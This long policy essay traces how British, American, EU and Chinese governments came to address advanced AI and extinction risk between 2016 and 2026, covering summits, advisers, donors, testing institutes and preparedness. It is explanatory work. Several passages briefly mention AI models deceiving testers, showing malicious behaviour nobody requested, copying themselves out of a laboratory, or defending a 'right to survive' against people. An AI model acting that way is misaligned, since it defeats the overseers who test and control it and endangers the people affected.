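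On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Sunak later quoted. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak had met those three leaders six days earlier, so the statement did not cause his first acknowledgement. It may well have influenced his next step, announcing the summit about a week later. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that point as "in a state of panic".

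It is hard to say how much of this effect came from the campaigners who organized the statement and how much from the executives who signed it. Good arguments and prominent supporters had not been enough to persuade the White House in 2016, when it held a consultation on AI. In a response that MIRI reprinted, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding of research on aligning AI with its users' values. President Obama also told *Wired* that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who were worried about superintelligent machines. The White House had therefore heard the argument from researchers, a leading laboratory and a famous businessman, but it still advised that superintelligence should have little impact on policy.

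Scientists persuaded some legislators directly. Wasil and Durgin quote Representative Don Beyer, who said that Congress could not ignore existential risk while thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about it, even if the chance was one in a thousand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Beyer was still working on the subject in 2026, when he helped write the SAFE AI Act. Yoshua Bengio told the same Senate committee as Amodei that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years".

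British policy institutes offered ministers more practical help. The government had cited one of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in its March 2023 white paper. That August, the centre and the Alan Turing Institute's security research unit published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for policymakers. The government had already announced the summit and recruited Ian Hogarth by then, so the guide could have influenced how ministers dealt with the risks but not their decision to address them.

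The more radical campaigners had very little effect on policy. Andrea Miotti's group, ControlAI, put three proposals to the Bletchley summit:

- A single international body, MAGIC, would do all research on the most advanced AI.
- Governments would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations anywhere else.
- Below that cap, developers of the larger models would have to show that they were safe before building them.

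Miotti also said in advance that the summit would be merely "adequate" if everyone present acknowledged a risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit further growth in the scale of models. The Bletchley Declaration does neither, so the summit failed by this standard. The proposed cap is also a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one, and crossing those thresholds brings duties rather than a ban. Phillips, a former special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology, wanted the government to promote a cap on computing power and "kill switches" for advanced models. Ministers took up the campaigners' subject but rejected most of their remedies, including both of these.

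### Advisers and expert panels

Several people who worried about advanced AI moved into the British government in 2023. Matt Clifford helped to design the taskforce in the spring, according to Time. He told the magazine that governments had ways to communicate with one another but had lacked ways to communicate with OpenAI and Anthropic. In early June, the Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) quoted him on the need to know how to control AI models, "because right now we don't". Hogarth became chair of the taskforce later that month, and its advisory board soon included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

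The taskforce turned from building British models to testing models for dangerous abilities after these advisers arrived, so they are a plausible cause. However, the statement of 24 May had already given the taskforce a role in AI safety, so Hogarth did not start the change. His essay against the race to "God-like AI" was also already public when Sunak chose him, so Sunak had probably begun to agree with him by then.

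The Institute for Government considered whether Sunak wanted a legacy or a distraction from problems at home, among other motives for the summit, but concluded that he thought the subject mattered, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. Miotti cites polls in which 82 percent of people wanted AI development to slow down. That is consistent with the Institute's reasoning, because people can want a slowdown without basing their vote on it.

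The International AI Safety Report resulted from the change in Britain rather than causing it, since governments commissioned it in November 2023 and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, credits the summit series with strengthening the science of frontier risk through the report's expert panel. Governments nominated the experts, and Clifford told MPs that the request was for people without large commercial interests. The panel could not make policy recommendations, which helped 28 countries agree on the report but also made it easy to ignore. At the Paris summit, weeks after the first edition, governments left catastrophic risk out of their main declaration.

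The latest edition, from February 2026, gave officials a shared account of what models could do and how well safeguards worked. But Burnham read to MPs from his own institute's letter. A private warning from officials who test the models probably influences a prime minister more than a long international assessment does.

### Donors and their fellows

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, distributes money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), who summarized the report for *Fortune*, described this as covert influence by an organization with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

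The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government, began with $2.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, and many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced Open Philanthropy money to another new institute. It also reported that the co-founder of another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was funding it himself.

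The fellows clearly had access, but there is less evidence of what they achieved with it. If they wanted strict rules, they had little success. Congress, where several of them worked, had passed no law on frontier models by the end of 2024, and its most prominent paper on AGI only encouraged committees to study the subject.

RAND, a research organization that Open Philanthropy also supported, is a more substantial case. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's head, Jason Matheny, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) noted that he had openly said RAND helped the White House draft Biden's AI order. The committee alleged that RAND played an "outsized role", especially in the section on safety. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The committee and RAND differ on how much influence RAND had, but both accept that it contributed to the drafting.

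The order's contents fit RAND's interests. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* identifies biosecurity as one of the few subjects on which the order is specific, and notes that RAND was then studying whether language models would help people make biological weapons. Yet seven years before the order, Matheny had helped lead work on the 2016 research plan, which included passages on self-improving machines. Donors may give people with established views more staff and a larger audience without changing those views.

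Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, also defended his role. He told the Washington Examiner, for its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, that he had strictly followed the law and ethics rules and reported only to Biden and his senior staff. He added that Trump had used the same legal authority to hire AI experts. The same article reports that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer weakens the suggestion that he stands to profit from AI policy, but it came two years after the fellowships had attracted criticism.

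The accusation returned in 2026 with larger numbers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a newspaper account of a report that put spending by a network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion. The report came from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. Even if the figure is right, a total for a whole network does not show whether the money changed any particular rule.

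### Security officials

National security helps to explain the form of the British institute. Clifford gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry two reasons why companies could not do all the testing themselves. First, they did not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats. Only governments have the secret knowledge about these threats, which is why GCHQ's involvement mattered. Second, competition would push companies to release models early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but Clifford doubted that it could wait that long again.

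Security officials also influenced who took part. Clifford said the organizers had always intended to discuss model testing only with "like-minded" countries that had a history of security cooperation. They never planned to invite China to the testing session, although China joined the broader discussions on both days.

After Trump took office in January 2025, his officials dropped the word "safety" and the tests for autonomous malicious behaviour, but kept the security work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. This suggests that concern about extinction was not the main force behind American AI policy, since more of the work addressing it should otherwise have continued.

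Some people who had worried about extinction now argued in terms of security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the national security commission, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI, so the paper brought together three of the groups that might have caused the change. Its central idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country tries to build superintelligence first, its rivals have reason to fear that it will lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They may therefore sabotage the project, by a cyberattack on a training run or, at the extreme, an attack on a data centre. The expectation of sabotage should deter everyone from trying.

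The Trump administration did not adopt this doctrine. Its declared goal was dominance, which Hendrycks and colleagues would expect to provoke sabotage. But it shared their view that AI is a matter of security and competition, which American commissions had held since 2021.

### How much was due to the models?

Clifford's explanation of the summit was mostly about the technology. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of $60 million, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much. He said that more investment reliably produced more capable models, but that even their creators could not predict what each new one could do. He concluded that governments had to act in the "calm before the storm".

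Clifford had an interest in presenting the decision as a response to facts, but what happened elsewhere supports his account. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the British and American governments, the EU's legislators and the Chinese Politburo had all given powerful AI models more attention. The new models were the one influence that reached all of them. The influence of British advisers cannot explain the Politburo's decision, nor can that of American donors explain why ministers in Brussels were already working on general-purpose systems.

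Improvements in AI models alone cannot explain the change in policy, because models kept improving through 2024 while governments became less interested in catastrophic risk. A government can respond to a more capable model by testing it or by trying to ensure that the next one is built domestically. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests several possible reasons for the declining interest, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry.

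The models of 2026 were more directly threatening because they could find and exploit flaws in software. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by a campaigner, credits Anthropic's Fable 5 with opening "a brief window of attention" and complains that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. This is useful evidence because a campaigner has good reason to credit campaigning rather than a model. The essay's account also fits the American order of June 2026, which is mostly about cybersecurity.

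### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. One version of the accusation is that leading AI companies exaggerated the danger to obtain regulation that smaller rivals could not afford to comply with. The Senate letter to Matheny makes this argument, alleging that Biden's order was preparation to "protect powerful and established AI companies".

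The rules that governments adopted do not fit this version well. The American reporting duty and the EU's duties on systemic risk applied above compute thresholds that few small companies could afford to reach. Most of the cost therefore fell on the companies that had supposedly asked for protection. Cheaper computing could bring smaller firms above the thresholds, but the EU can raise its own.

Miotti makes nearly the opposite complaint, that companies captured the process by keeping the rules weak. Under the "responsible scaling" policies that Anthropic and others promoted in 2023, each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and can abandon its policy if it thinks a competitor is being reckless. "Responsible capability scaling" was on the summit's agenda, and the summit's testing agreement was voluntary. Clifford acknowledged to MPs that the nine companies that signed it could in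 theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

This second charge is better supported, at least for Britain. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, answered it by pointing to the institute, which the government had set up as an outside check on the companies. He said it had hired experts from universities and industry, and that many people in industry agreed they needed outside scrutiny. This is a good account of the government's intentions, but the institute has no legal powers, so it still depends on the companies it examines.

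Recruiting from industry also created conflicts of interest. Byline Times (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, who joined the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million. The department did not respond when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Few people without such connections knew how to test these models in 2023, which was a reason for the department to publish its recruits' interests.

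### The charge of distraction

Critics of the Bletchley summit argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from bias, surveillance and job losses. Their argument implies that AI companies benefited, because a focus on distant risks restricts them less than rules on products they already sell.

Mian told MPs that the supposed conflict between the two kinds of risk was "massively oversold". He said that the civil society groups at the summit did not divide neatly into two camps, and that the companies also worked on bias. Clifford counted bias as a safety risk, and described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people whose questions suggested they were working class. But he said that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, so the critics were right about its emphasis.

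Later events support the critics' prediction more than their explanation, because present harms lost attention mostly to priorities other than extinction risk. Britain removed bias from its institute's work in February 2025 while turning towards growth and national security. The EU, whose technical standards were late, delayed its rules for hiring software but kept those for the most capable models. Neither decision depended on a belief that extinction was near.

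### Britain, the United States, the EU and China

The evidence best supports the view that a small group of advisers, working with a receptive prime minister, drove the change in Britain in 2023. The release of GPT-4 gave them an opportunity, and warnings from AI companies made concern about the danger respectable. The 2021 strategy shows that this concern had reached Whitehall before ChatGPT, but the concern led to little until someone close to the prime minister took it up.

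By 2026 the institute itself had become an influence. According to Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself before he took office and was trying to fit it into plans for decentralization and public services. His main advisers on AI were Josh Simons, formerly of Meta, and Antonio Weiss, an expert on digital government. Neither was known for warning about loss of control. The letter from the institute's directors, helped by the cyberattacks, is therefore the most likely reason for the change. American policy also caused concern. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that Washington had shown it could withdraw models that British networks might depend on.

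In the United States, White House staff and outside security experts, including RAND, did the most to shape Biden's order. They were responding to models that the companies themselves described as dangerous. The 2026 measures came mainly from concern about cyberattacks, and the June order gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Donors and safety campaigners can claim much less credit for these measures, since the administration rejected most of their arguments. Trump chose the name "Super Intelligence" himself.

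In the EU, the change came first in legislation and for more ordinary reasons. Member governments began work on general-purpose systems in 2021 because the draft law placed duties on the wrong firms. ChatGPT made the problem urgent, and legislators then borrowed their wording on control from the Bletchley Declaration. Industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the Commission in 2023 as civil society did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Company lobbying probably weakened the rules, but the largest developers still received binding duties.

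In China, the country's own scientists seem most likely to have driven the change, though there is little evidence. Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Binxing, a network security specialist, who warned in 2020 that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could fight people. In 2024 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Bengio and Stuart Russell in a statement on catastrophic risks from misuse and loss of control. China's cybersecurity standards committee listed similar dangers that September. The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced the committee, but published statements do not show how their views reached it. Its members could also have learned of the same risks from the Bletchley Declaration, which their government had signed.

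## Did early dismissal leave governments less prepared?

The advisers who got governments to act in 2023 had to start almost from nothing, because no public body in Britain, the United States or the EU was testing the most capable models. Earlier strategies may be part of the reason, since many implied that governments could deal with general AI later. The hypothesis is that governments that dismissed general AI before 2023 built less policy capacity than those that acknowledged it, and then acted later or less well.

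If early dismissal left governments less prepared, a government that acknowledged general AI early should have had preparations in place by November 2022, such as a team, a budget or a method of testing, and should have acted sooner after ChatGPT came out. A memo rejecting a monitoring team on the grounds that superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" would be close to proof. It would count against the hypothesis if both kinds of government were equally unprepared in 2022, or if a dismissive one acted first.

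Only a few governments can be compared, and they differ in much more than their strategies. Looking at what happened to two promises, one from each kind of government, is therefore at least as informative as comparing the governments overall.

### The American milestone reports

When the National Science and Technology Council set superintelligence aside in 2016, it also asked its subcommittee on machine learning and AI to keep an up-to-date list of milestones towards general AI and report on them regularly.

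The subcommittee had less than ten months to do this after the report came out. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation by the subcommittee's co-chair Michael Garris, gives the dates of its charter as 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017. By the time of the presentation, a foreign affairs officer from the State Department had replaced Ed Felten as the other co-chair. Garris included milestones in his summary of the 2016 recommendations, but his slide on the subcommittee's own coordinating work lists research topics, such as machine learning and ways of evaluating AI, and does not mention milestones.

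By 2018 the Trump administration had taken over. Metz (2018), in *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, reported that the White House science office still had no director and that four other senior posts were unfilled. AI specialists told Metz that the administration had done little to follow up the 2016 reports, though Michael Kratsios, who was running the office, said these worries were unfounded. The specialists were concerned mainly about competition with China, but the vacancies also left the office poorly placed to receive regular briefings about general AI.

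In June 2018 Representative Brenda Lawrence introduced a bill to make the recommendation mandatory. It would have required the subcommittee to report to Congress every year, according to Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Act of 2018 or the AIR Act of 2018* (2018). The bill went to a House committee the day it was introduced, and ProPublica's *H.R.6090* (2018) lists no later action.

The subcommittee continued to work after its original charter ended. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) shows that in November 2018 the subcommittee was taking instructions from a new committee of senior research officials. These officials discussed data, computing, training and how to track agencies' progress on the national research plan. A year later the council published a progress report on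 federal AI research from 2016 to 2019. Edwards (2019) summarized it in *White House Issues Progress Report on Federal Investments*.

The government was therefore monitoring its own research programme, not how close anyone was to general AI. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt to translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. Researchers had told the council in 2016 that a single method replacing several would be a milestone, so a milestone report should have covered GPT-2. Officials may have briefed the White House privately, but no milestone report or revised list is public.

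This history gives the hypothesis some support. The council had told its successors that superintelligence should hardly affect policy, which made the monitoring easy to drop. But the council had also asked for that monitoring, and its successors neglected much else in the 2016 reports.

### The British risk assessment

Britain is the better test because the government had acknowledged the long-term risk of general AI in its 2021 strategy and told the Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of such risks and of the government's own technical expertise. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who research extreme risks, welcomed the strategy's "important commitments" on horizon scanning, monitoring progress and safety research.

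In February 2021 the UK Government had already named "AI monitoring" as a planned function of another body, the advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but said it was still considering what the centre should do.

By late 2022 the Office for AI had published no assessment of long-term risk. It had worked on regulation instead, and the government had issued a policy statement on regulation in July. On 20 February 2023, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the office was working "at pace" on a white paper and the government would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning" for immediate and long-term risks. Seventeen months earlier, the government had promised to have horizon scanning in place within a year.

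The office may have done more in private, but if so, specialists outside government did not think it was enough. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarizes evidence that Jess Whittlestone, the think tank's head of AI policy, co-wrote for a House of Commons committee. The evidence called for institutions that could supply expertise and spot gaps in regulation, and for rules that anticipated extreme risks. The call for institutions is close to what the office was supposed to be assessing.

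The government did eventually set up something like the promised system. The Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, dates from autumn 2023, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It continuously identifies and assesses risks and keeps a register of them. It began two years after the strategy and nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, in a department that did not exist in 2021. Shortly before the team started work, Janjeva and colleagues had found that Britain was not resilient enough to the risks of AI, according to CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023).

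Ministers have remained vague about general AI itself. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had assessed how superintelligent AI might affect national security. Baroness Lloyd replied that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and referred to the role of the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

An MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the security minister, Dan Jarvis, answered that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. A chronic risk is a continuing problem, whereas an acute one comes with a scenario that emergency planners can rehearse. The label suits a slow problem, such as the spread of disinformation,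 better than a sudden one, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory.

By November 2022, the American government had deferred the subject of general AI and the British government had acknowledged it, but neither had a visible system for following progress towards it. This counts heavily against the hypothesis that early dismissal left governments less prepared, at least for the period before ChatGPT.

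### Capacity now

The comparison looks different after 2023. The figures in the table come from different years and cover different kinds of work, so they allow only a rough ranking.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of general AI before 2023 | Acknowledgement (2021) | Deferral (2016) | Weak acknowledgement (2017) | Deferral, in dismissive terms (2018) |
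| Main body | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Office | National institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | No reliable public figure | More than 125, for all its AI work (2025) | Staff of existing public bodies (2025) |
| Budget | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million (2024) | About €9 million for outside help with safety evaluations (2025); no comparable total | No separate budget announced at its launch (2025) |
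| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary; up to 30 days for some models under the June 2026 order | Can demand it by law | Voluntary |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None of its own; the Commerce Department has used export controls (June 2026) | Can demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines (since August 2026) | None of its own |

Britain leads in money and technical staff. Its institute's yearly budget is more than eight times what Congress allowed the American one for 2024. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy have their own money for testing. But the June 2026 order on frontier models did not close the gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the order's new clearinghouse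 on software flaws. It is also unclear which agency should do some of the technical work, including designing the tests.

Differences in staff and money give fairly good support to the hypothesis that early dismissal left governments less prepared. The United Kingdom, which acknowledged general AI in 2021, has the largest testing institute, while France, whose 2018 report dismissed the singularity as a myth, has a network of existing bodies.

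The ranking is very different when governments are compared by their legal powers. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, Britain has no legislation or regulation specific to AI. The EU has the strongest powers, although its Parliament cut the warning about losing control from its 2017 resolution. The United States, where officials had deferred the subject in 2016, was the first to put a legal duty on the developers of frontier models, in October 2023.

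Even Britain's lead in testing may owe little to its 2021 strategy. Britain already had DeepMind in London and research centres on extreme risks in Oxford and Cambridge long before then. People from these circles could have inspired the strategy's passage on general AI and later joined or advised the institute, and the institute might have been just as likely without the passage.

### Relying on the companies

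Outside the EU, developers decide whether to give governments models to test, however many testers those governments employ. The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps in the American scheme: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Earlier agreements that the standards agency NIST made with Anthropic and OpenAI had similar limits, since they did not include other frontier companies or provide for publishing the results.

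The accord that company heads signed at the White House in September 2026 depends on the companies even more. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, the one-page accord calls for each company to have its own controls and safety team, undergo independent audits, and set up a board committee that checks whether problems get fixed. Only the audits come from outside the company, and the company would presumably choose and pay the auditors, who may be reluctant to offend a client.

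An India Narrative article relayed by IANS concluded that Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. This is weak evidence alone, and slightly overstated, since CAISI does test models. But the Congressional Research Service's account of the June order also suggests this dependence.

British ministers describe their own institute's job more ambitiously. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, they said in January 2026 that it builds an evidence base on emerging risks so that the government can prepare for them, including for "very rapid AI progress". But if the institute reports that five models it examined were safe, ministers still learn nothing about a sixth that its developer chose not to share, and more staff would not fix this weakness.

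An earlier start would have solved only part of this problem. A team that began work in 2017 would have had six years to develop tests before GPT-4, and the government would have had less need to recruit its first testers hurriedly from industry. But experience would not have given officials a right to see a model. The EU obtained that right by passing a law, but its AI Office has still had to pay contractors to help with evaluations.

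### Were the right policies "almost exactly the same"?

The 2016 council defended its deferral by claiming that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. This claim can now be tested against the four main measures that governments have adopted since 2023 for the most capable models. If the council was right, ordinary work on the risks of 2016, such as biased software, accidents with driverless cars and poor computer security, should have led to the same measures.

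| Measure since 2023 | Closest work on near-term risks in 2016 | Would that work have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Sharing safety data about aircraft and cars | Largely |
| Security of model weights | Protecting AI applications against attack | Partly |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Testing products for bias and accidents | The methods, but few of the subjects |
| Reporting of training compute | None | No |

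Incident reporting has the clearest precedent. The council noted that commercial aviation had ways to share data on incidents, whereas the car industry consistently reported only fatal accidents. Without data on near misses, a maker of driverless cars has to drive them many more miles to show that they are safe. The council therefore wanted the Department of Transportation to get companies to share more data. If officials had then spent seven years collecting near misses from car makers, they would have found it natural to ask AI laboratories for theirs. The laboratories' incidents would have been harder to verify than crashes on public roads, which have witnesses, because the company may be the only one to know that a model deceived its testers.

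The council also wanted AI applications to have sound cybersecurity, to keep data confidential and systems working. That would have led a hospital to protect its patients' records and diagnostic software, but it would not obviously have led anyone to guard a model's weights against a foreign intelligence service, because a stolen image classifier was mostly a commercial loss. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights, however, gets all its abilities and can remove the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service reports that Trump, in a June 2026 memorandum, told security officials to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology.

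The difference between the two periods is clearest in testing. The council's example of a failure was a program that usually captioned photographs accurately but gave some dark-skinned people a racist label. More tests of how it labelled faces might have caught this. Such tests are meant to find products that do their job badly, but a model that gives clear instructions for growing a dangerous virus when asked is doing its task well. Testers can still use the same methods, however. In black-box testing, which the council described, they feed a system invented inputs and watch what it does, which can reveal either prejudice or knowledge of pathogens.

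Hacking is a partial exception, because officials were already interested in it. In August 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws. If an agency had repeated the contest every year, it would have had a useful record of how fast these abilities were growing.

None of the listed near-term risks would have led to compute reporting. A small hiring program can be as biased as a large one, so an official worried about bias has no reason to ask how much computation its training used. The closest thing in the 2016 report is a request that companies tell the government when they expect to reach milestones, which the council made because of general AI.

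The claim was therefore too strong. The council could reply that it meant only the near to medium term, and that 2023 fell after that. This is a fair defence of the wording, but it does little to defend the policy, because officials were supposed to learn from milestone reports when the near term had ended, and those reports never appeared.

Recent American policy offers more support for the council's position. The second Trump administration has shown little interest in superintelligence in the older sense of the word, yet it tests models for hacking ability, wants to protect data centres and collects information on software flaws. A government afraid of losing control of AI would do the same. The two sets of policies have moved closer because products on sale now pose some dangers that looked speculative in 2016. They still differ over tests for deception and for malicious behaviour that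 no user requested, which Biden's officials wanted and Trump's left out of the June order.

### Other reasons why governments were unprepared

Governments often fail to carry out plans that have nothing to do with general AI. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether up to 220 American agencies had met requirements to be open about their use of AI. Nearly half had not published the required list of AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Their paper *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* attributed such failures to a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap". Listing its own software is far easier for an agency than judging how close the world is to general AI, and agencies had much firmer instructions to do it. A government that failed to list its AI uses would probably have neglected to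 assess progress toward general AI, even if its reports had taken superintelligence seriously.

Changes of government explain a good deal of the lack of preparation in the United States. O'Reilly's book chapter *The OSTP Obsession Continues* describes how the 2016 election ended many initiatives and AI had to wait behind coal, oil and trucking. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty within a day of returning to office in 2025. Britain kept the same governing party from 2021 to 2023, but it had three prime ministers in 2022 alone, which probably hindered a small office with a long-term task.

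Pay is a weaker explanation of the differences between countries. AI companies pay far more than any government, and the 2016 council already recommended exchange schemes for hard-to-fill posts. But the British institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, close to the $195,200 ceiling on most American federal salaries in 2025. Britain seems to have gained more from hiring quickly and offering such salaries to people without long civil service careers than from a higher limit.

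The size of a country's AI industry can move its government toward stricter or looser rules. In November 2023 France, together with Germany and Italy, tried to replace the binding rules planned for foundation models in the AI Act with self-regulation. French ministers had a promising young company, Mistral, to protect, which explains France's reluctance to regulate at least as well as a 2018 report does. The United States has the largest AI industry, and within three years its government has imposed a reporting duty, revoked it and then forced a company to withdraw two models.

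The remaining factor is the choices of individual leaders, which changed faster than anything else. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence for the American People* listed military investment in AI and trials of automation in government services among the first Trump administration's achievements. According to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, Kratsios reduced the administration's current plan to three priorities in January 2026: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Testing was not among them, but within five months Trump signed an order partly about testing.

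Britain's taskforce is the most striking case, since it became a working institute about six months after the government announced it. If a determined prime minister can do this so quickly, a decade of silence or dismissal is not much of an obstacle. The vague acknowledgement in 2021 may have helped only a little, by making the subject familiar to officials, but the Office for AI had that familiarity from the beginning and achieved very little with it.

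Although a government can hire experts within months, it cannot go back and collect seven years of measurements, so the institute had no earlier results to compare new models with.

### Would rules made in 2016 have been bad ones?

Acting early can also do harm. A law written in 2016 would have predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. People then worried about robots and programs that learned by trial and error, and one of the council's milestones was a robot that could clean a house. A law based on those examples might have burdened robot makers without covering chatbots. Even the European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act needed major changes within two years to deal with large language models.

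American drone policy shows how a regulator can act early and still adjust its rules later. The Federal Aviation Administration opened a register of drones in December 2015. Its first general rule for commercial drones, in August 2016, covered those under 55 pounds and let them fly only in daylight, below 400 feet and within the operator's sight. The agency planned to relax these limits as it gathered safety evidence. This worked partly because everyone agreed on what a drone was and how much it weighed. In 2016 nobody knew which property of an AI system to use instead of weight. Training compute became an obvious candidate only after researchers showed, around 2020, how consistently language models improve with more of it.

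The case for binding rules on general AI in 2016 is therefore weak, but a government can prepare in other ways. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect people. They reasoned that legislation will always be slower than the technology, so officials need early, reliable information to decide when and where to step in. The same measurements would reveal biased products now and could later give officials warning of a much more powerful system.

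Clark co-founded Anthropic, and a company that builds frontier models may well prefer a government that measures AI systems to one that bans them. Officials might also measure the wrong things, as they would have if they had tracked only household robots. But a mistaken measurement does much less harm than a mistaken law, because officials can change it without asking a legislature. The argument also does not depend on any view of when general AI will arrive, so the council, which had recommended something similar itself, could have accepted it in 2016.

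Governments missed the years when the field was easiest to follow. In 2016, as the council observed, universities and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research and regularly published their results. A few officials with time to read could have followed the field closely for several years at almost no cost. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size and training compute secret, so governments that wanted those details had to ask for them.
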